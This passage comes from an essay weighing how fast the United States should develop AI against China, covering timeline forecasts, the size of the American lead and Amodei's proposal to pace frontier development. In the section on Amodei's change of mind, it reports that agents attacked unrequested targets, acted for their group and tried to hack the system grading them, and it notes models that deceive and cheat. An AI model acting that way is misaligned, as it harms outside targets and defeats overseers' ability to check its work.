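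Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the United States could still have waited safely, because its atomic bombs would have deterred an attack and it could have built a hydrogen bomb soon after seeing the Soviets test one. Both men may have been right, since restraint might have done the United States little harm even if it did not stop the Soviet programme. York's argument applies to AI only if the country that comes second still has a working deterrent and enough time to catch up.

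## How the case changes with the time left

Time to catch up matters at least as much with AI as it did with the hydrogen bomb. Chip factories, weapons, treaties and safety research can all take years, so the right policy for a given lead over China may depend on whether human-level AI is ten years or 18 months away.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

The shortest prominent forecasts got much shorter in the autumn of 2026. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They meant a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would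 exist before 2028.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's forecasts moved unevenly during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly. METR then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their historical rate. The forecasters calculated that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

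Forecasts that move this far because of one estimate may move back. The forecasters also couldn't determine why their model hadn't captured the change. Their simpler calculations, which mostly extend recent trends, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 falls in the same period. Fortune (2026) describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, whereas the "research intern" that OpenAI says it already has carries out well-defined tasks from people. An AI that did excellent machine-learning research might still be a poor lawyer or engineer, so even if OpenAI meets its target, human-level AI could come some time later.

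Ding has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. In ChinAI he compares AGI to the basketball player Bruno Caboclo, "always two years away from being two years away". In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sixteen months later, Anthropic's May 2026 paper looked to 2028, still about two years away. Jack Clark (2025), another Anthropic founder, told a House committee that "powerful AI" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%, and so far the doubt looks justified.

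Other forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Seven weeks later a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

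*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, imagined AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That pace on its own would move the transition to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, progress was closer to 75% of the scenario's pace.

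| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Kreps, 2025 | Full AGI | 15 to 30 years |

Kreps wrote before the events of 2026 and might give a shorter range today. Ding probably would not, since he thinks AI may take ten years or more to change national power even if the models arrive soon. Companies also have reasons to announce early dates, which attract investors and make their policy requests seem urgent. But the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who want development to slow down, expect human-level AI sooner than most companies do.

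### The same lead with ten years or 18 months left

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and could speed up by four months. The table shows the effect if human-level AI would otherwise arrive in 120 months or in 18 months.

| | 120 months left | 18 months left |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the remaining time that a four-month speed-up removes | 3% | 22% |
| A weapon that takes 24 months to field | Arrives eight years before human-level AI | Arrives six months after it |
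| A chip factory that takes four years to build | Ready with six years to spare | Not ready |
| An arms treaty that takes eight years to negotiate | Signed with two years to spare | Barely begun |

If human-level AI is ten years away, drones, targeting software and cyber weapons that use less capable AI could decide a war over Taiwan before it arrives. Adopting them faster would then help the armed forces for years. If human-level AI is 18 months away, most weapons the Pentagon ordered today would arrive too late to matter before then, and the military case for speed would depend almost entirely on what human-level AI could do.

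Chips already in place matter much more when time is short. Sytsma's estimates for building a data centre start at 15 months, so with 18 months left both countries would rely mostly on chips they already owned or had on order. The American advantage of about nine to one would probably hold. With ten years left, China would have time to build several generations of factories, and perhaps to make the lithography machines it can't legally buy.

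Safety research is harder to compare because nobody knows how fast it reduces the danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 40% if human-level AI arrived today, and each further year of research halves it. With 18 months left, the risk on arrival would be about 14.1%, and a four-month speed-up would raise it to 17.8%, an increase of 3.7 percentage points. In the earlier break-even calculation, for someone who thought a Chinese win half as good as an American one, a speed-up that raised America's chance of winning by two points justified only about one point of added risk.

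With ten years left, the same speed-up would add about 0.01 points. These numbers are invented and probably make a long wait look safer than it would be, since research on today's models may not apply to those of 2036. But they do show why speeding up by four months can do much more harm when less time is left.

The time left also affects what diplomats can achieve. At the pace of the 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing, they might set up a working incident hotline and some shared tests in another 18 months. The talks would have to move much faster to produce a limit on AI research with inspectors to check compliance.

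Forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon usually assume that AI speeds up its own development, which would also make a lead compound. At 1.9 times the historical rate, an eight-month lead already equals about 15 months of progress at the historical rate. At five times, it would equal 40 months. If progress instead stays fairly steady for ten years, China will have many chances to copy, catch up or pull ahead in some field, and today's lead will be a poor guide to who is ahead at the end.

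### Arguments for speed with ten years left

If Chinese factories will eventually close the American lead in compute, a supporter of speed can argue that the United States should use its lead early and reach human-level AI before that happens. Anthropic describes America's task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage" in compute, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold lead in compute is worth one to two years.

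Reaching human-level systems a few months sooner makes little difference if the American lead in compute erodes over a decade. Suppose the nine-to-one advantage halves every three years. After ten years, the United States would have slightly less compute than China (0.89 to 1). If American developers reached human-level systems four months earlier, the ratio would be 0.96 to 1. To reach them while the United States still had 4.5 times as much compute as China, they would have to do so seven years earlier.

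Slowing the decline in the US compute advantage would do more. If chip controls stretched the advantage's halving time from three years to four, the United States would still have about 1.6 times as much compute as China after ten years. But if Ding is right that controls push China to build its own industry sooner, they could shorten the halving time. If it fell to two years, China would have more than three times as much compute as the United States after ten years. So the argument from a shrinking advantage is mostly about chip policy, and Anthropic uses it that way.

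Idle compute is another reason to move early. If companies keep buying chips but don't train the largest models they could, spare capacity builds up, and whoever finally uses it can jump several steps at once without studying the models in between. In 2023, OpenAI gave this as a reason for preferring that AGI come early and gradually. For example, if available compute doubles every year and developers keep their largest training runs at today's size for three years, they can then train a model with eight times the compute. If the runs had grown every year, researchers would have had two intermediate models to learn from.

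A badly designed pause does carry that danger, though chips rarely go unused. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure facilities because the model might have had critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers used the chips for other models instead, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concludes that discussions of the pace of AI should also cover where displaced computing power will go.

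Chips busy with other work can still cause a jump, because a company could quickly move them back to its strongest model. Raising any limit in steps, instead of lifting it all at once, would address this. Going faster now would help much less. If compute doubles every year, reaching human-level AI four months sooner would leave its developers with about 21% less compute than they would have had otherwise. The reduction may be even smaller, because faster progress brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips.

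### Arguments for speed with 18 months left

When time is short, the case for speed is that there may be no second chance. Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins, and that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). If AI is about to improve itself, a few months' lead could grow into a lead of several generations of weapons. Officials can't be sure that an apparent eight-month lead isn't really five months, so even one more month might be worth a lot.

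If China shared three-quarters of the speed-up, as in the earlier example, gaining one month of lead would cut the time left from 18 months to 14. That is a larger share of the remaining time than the same speed-up would take on a longer timeline. The United States would also need the extra month less, because China would not have time to build a rival chip industry.

Theft could cancel the gain from speeding up. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Moving faster would leave less time to build better security.

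A supporter of speeding up can reply that getting capable AI sooner need not leave people less prepared, since OpenAI expects its planned AI researcher could also do safety research. But OpenAI also says it can't assume safety will keep pace and doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. If AI advances so quickly that a few months could decide the contest between two countries, people will also have only a few months to notice that a system is ignoring its instructions.

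Someone who expects human-level AI within 18 months has a strong reason to oppose a long American halt that China doesn't join. They have a much weaker reason to want developers to speed up, unless a month of lead is worth far more than four months of preparation.

### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei also expects very powerful AI soon, but he has recently concluded that developers should slow down. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he agreed with the objection that China would "just jump ahead and beat us" if America slowed itself down with legislation, calling it "absolutely correct". Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* ("Dario Amodei calls for slowing the development of AI") that in January 2026 Amodei still thought it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop AI, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

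On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

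By pacing, Amodei means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. They would go on training models. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators report incidents and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to this step alone.
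2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers have something useful to study. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

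Under the plan, as summarised in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei and Bessent agree that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but Bessent wants to protect an American lead, while Amodei is willing to give up part of it.

### The lead as time to spend

A cautious government couldn't use its whole lead for extra safety work. Suppose it estimates the lead at eight months. It might keep two months in reserve so that the United States still arrives first, and subtract another three because the estimate could be wrong by that much. That leaves three months for the safety work.

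Three months is well short of Amodei's year or two, but three months of lead may allow a longer delay. Chinese laboratories learn from American models, so they would probably slow down too. If they lost half a month for every month that American developers gave up, American developers could delay for six months and lose only three months of their lead. Gan's two-country model implies the same ratio, since a leader that stops takes 12 months to lose a six-month lead.

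| Measured lead | Lead available to spend | Time gained if China slows half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 8 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 14 months |

Most recent estimates of the lead fall between three and nine months, so the usable lead ranges from nothing to about eight months. If American agencies could cut the possible error in measuring the lead from three months to one, two more months of it would become usable. Gaining the same two months through speed alone would take an eight-month speed-up if China shared three-quarters of it. But measurement may get harder if Chinese companies stop publishing their best models.

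The lead is also worth more when less time is left. With ten years left, a three-month pause would mostly produce research on models that will soon be obsolete, and the lead may change many times before it matters. With 18 months left, the same pause would add 17% to the time available. Aschenbrenner wanted to save the lead for the most dangerous moment, and Gan's figures support him because they put most of the danger near the end. But a government that waits for that moment may recognise it too late.

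In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law. One would use some of this time by requiring a company that built a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are the middle of wide ranges.

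The example allows three months of delay, so a two-month delay fits, but a five-month delay fits only if Chinese laboratories also slow down. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, so it risks little of the American lead but also gains little time.

Parrack argues that pacing might cause no overall delay, because working at full speed causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents. Work that takes 18 months at full speed takes 20 months at 90% speed. If the slower pace avoided more than two months of stoppages, the slower developer would finish first. That is plausible for a company with setbacks like OpenAI's, but there is no good evidence yet on how many of those stoppages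 a slower pace would have prevented.

Parrack's case for using the time to improve security is stronger, because American laboratories are not on course to withstand theft by a foreign state. Taking a month to protect model weights shortens the lead but makes the rest of it less likely to be lost to theft.

### Objections to Amodei's plan

Thiessen warned in September that Americans might "panic, hit the brakes" and lose the race, and he rejected a nuclear-style freeze. Amodei isn't proposing such a freeze, and his November essay calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

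In UnHerd, Leavy called the September plan a gift to China. On the numbers above, the plan would give up at most three months of an eight-month lead, and Amodei would keep the export controls that hold China back. Leavy's argument is stronger if a slowdown is easier to start than to stop. Amodei would let an agency extend the waiting period substantially, and officials who worried mainly about safety could make it longer than the country's lead. The law would need some way to tie the length of the wait to up-to-date estimates of China's progress.

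Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump and his allies dismiss the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving. Congress is divided, and Garekar thinks major safety legislation is unlikely before a serious incident. Without such legislation, the second step depends on companies that compete for the same customers.

Some people who want more regulation also suspect self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might benefit the leading company. Karpf therefore objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's plan partly meets this concern by asking governments to impose the rules, but a company that writes the first draft of its own regulation has a large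 influence on the final rules.

The Chinese response was hostile. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) relayed criticism from the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Sputnik is Russian state media and neither outlet is impartial, but the reaction points to a difficulty. Amodei wants China's help with the third step but also wants to restrict its access to chips, so Beijing may see the offer to coordinate as an attempt to keep it behind the United States.

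Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A better benchmark score doesn't supply the minerals, factories and trained units that a drone force needs. He also shares the worry that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to act first.

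He finds a deeper contradiction in the essay. Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, yet expects it to obey the Chinese government well enough for that government to dominate other countries. Amodei briefly addresses this, writing that Chinese projects will risk losing control of AI and that, even if they avoid this, they could dominate democracies militarily. Those are separate dangers, and both could be real. But Amodei also describes American companies as "carefully preventing" such risks, even though their failure to do so prompted the essay.

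How much of its lead the United States should keep in reserve depends on how dangerous it would be for China to be first. If being first by a month would let China dominate the world, the United States needs a large reserve. If it would put the United States at a temporary disadvantage in a few fields, a two-month reserve may be more than enough, and the United States could use more of its lead for safety.

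Lifland thinks Amodei would slow down too little. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help, and expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. No estimate of the American lead is that long, so the rest of the time has to come from an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, but he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

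Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, which is close to Amodei's limit. They disagree mainly about whether the United States should pause before China agrees to. Lifland would do so, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, while Amodei would pause only as part of a verifiable freeze that China had joined.
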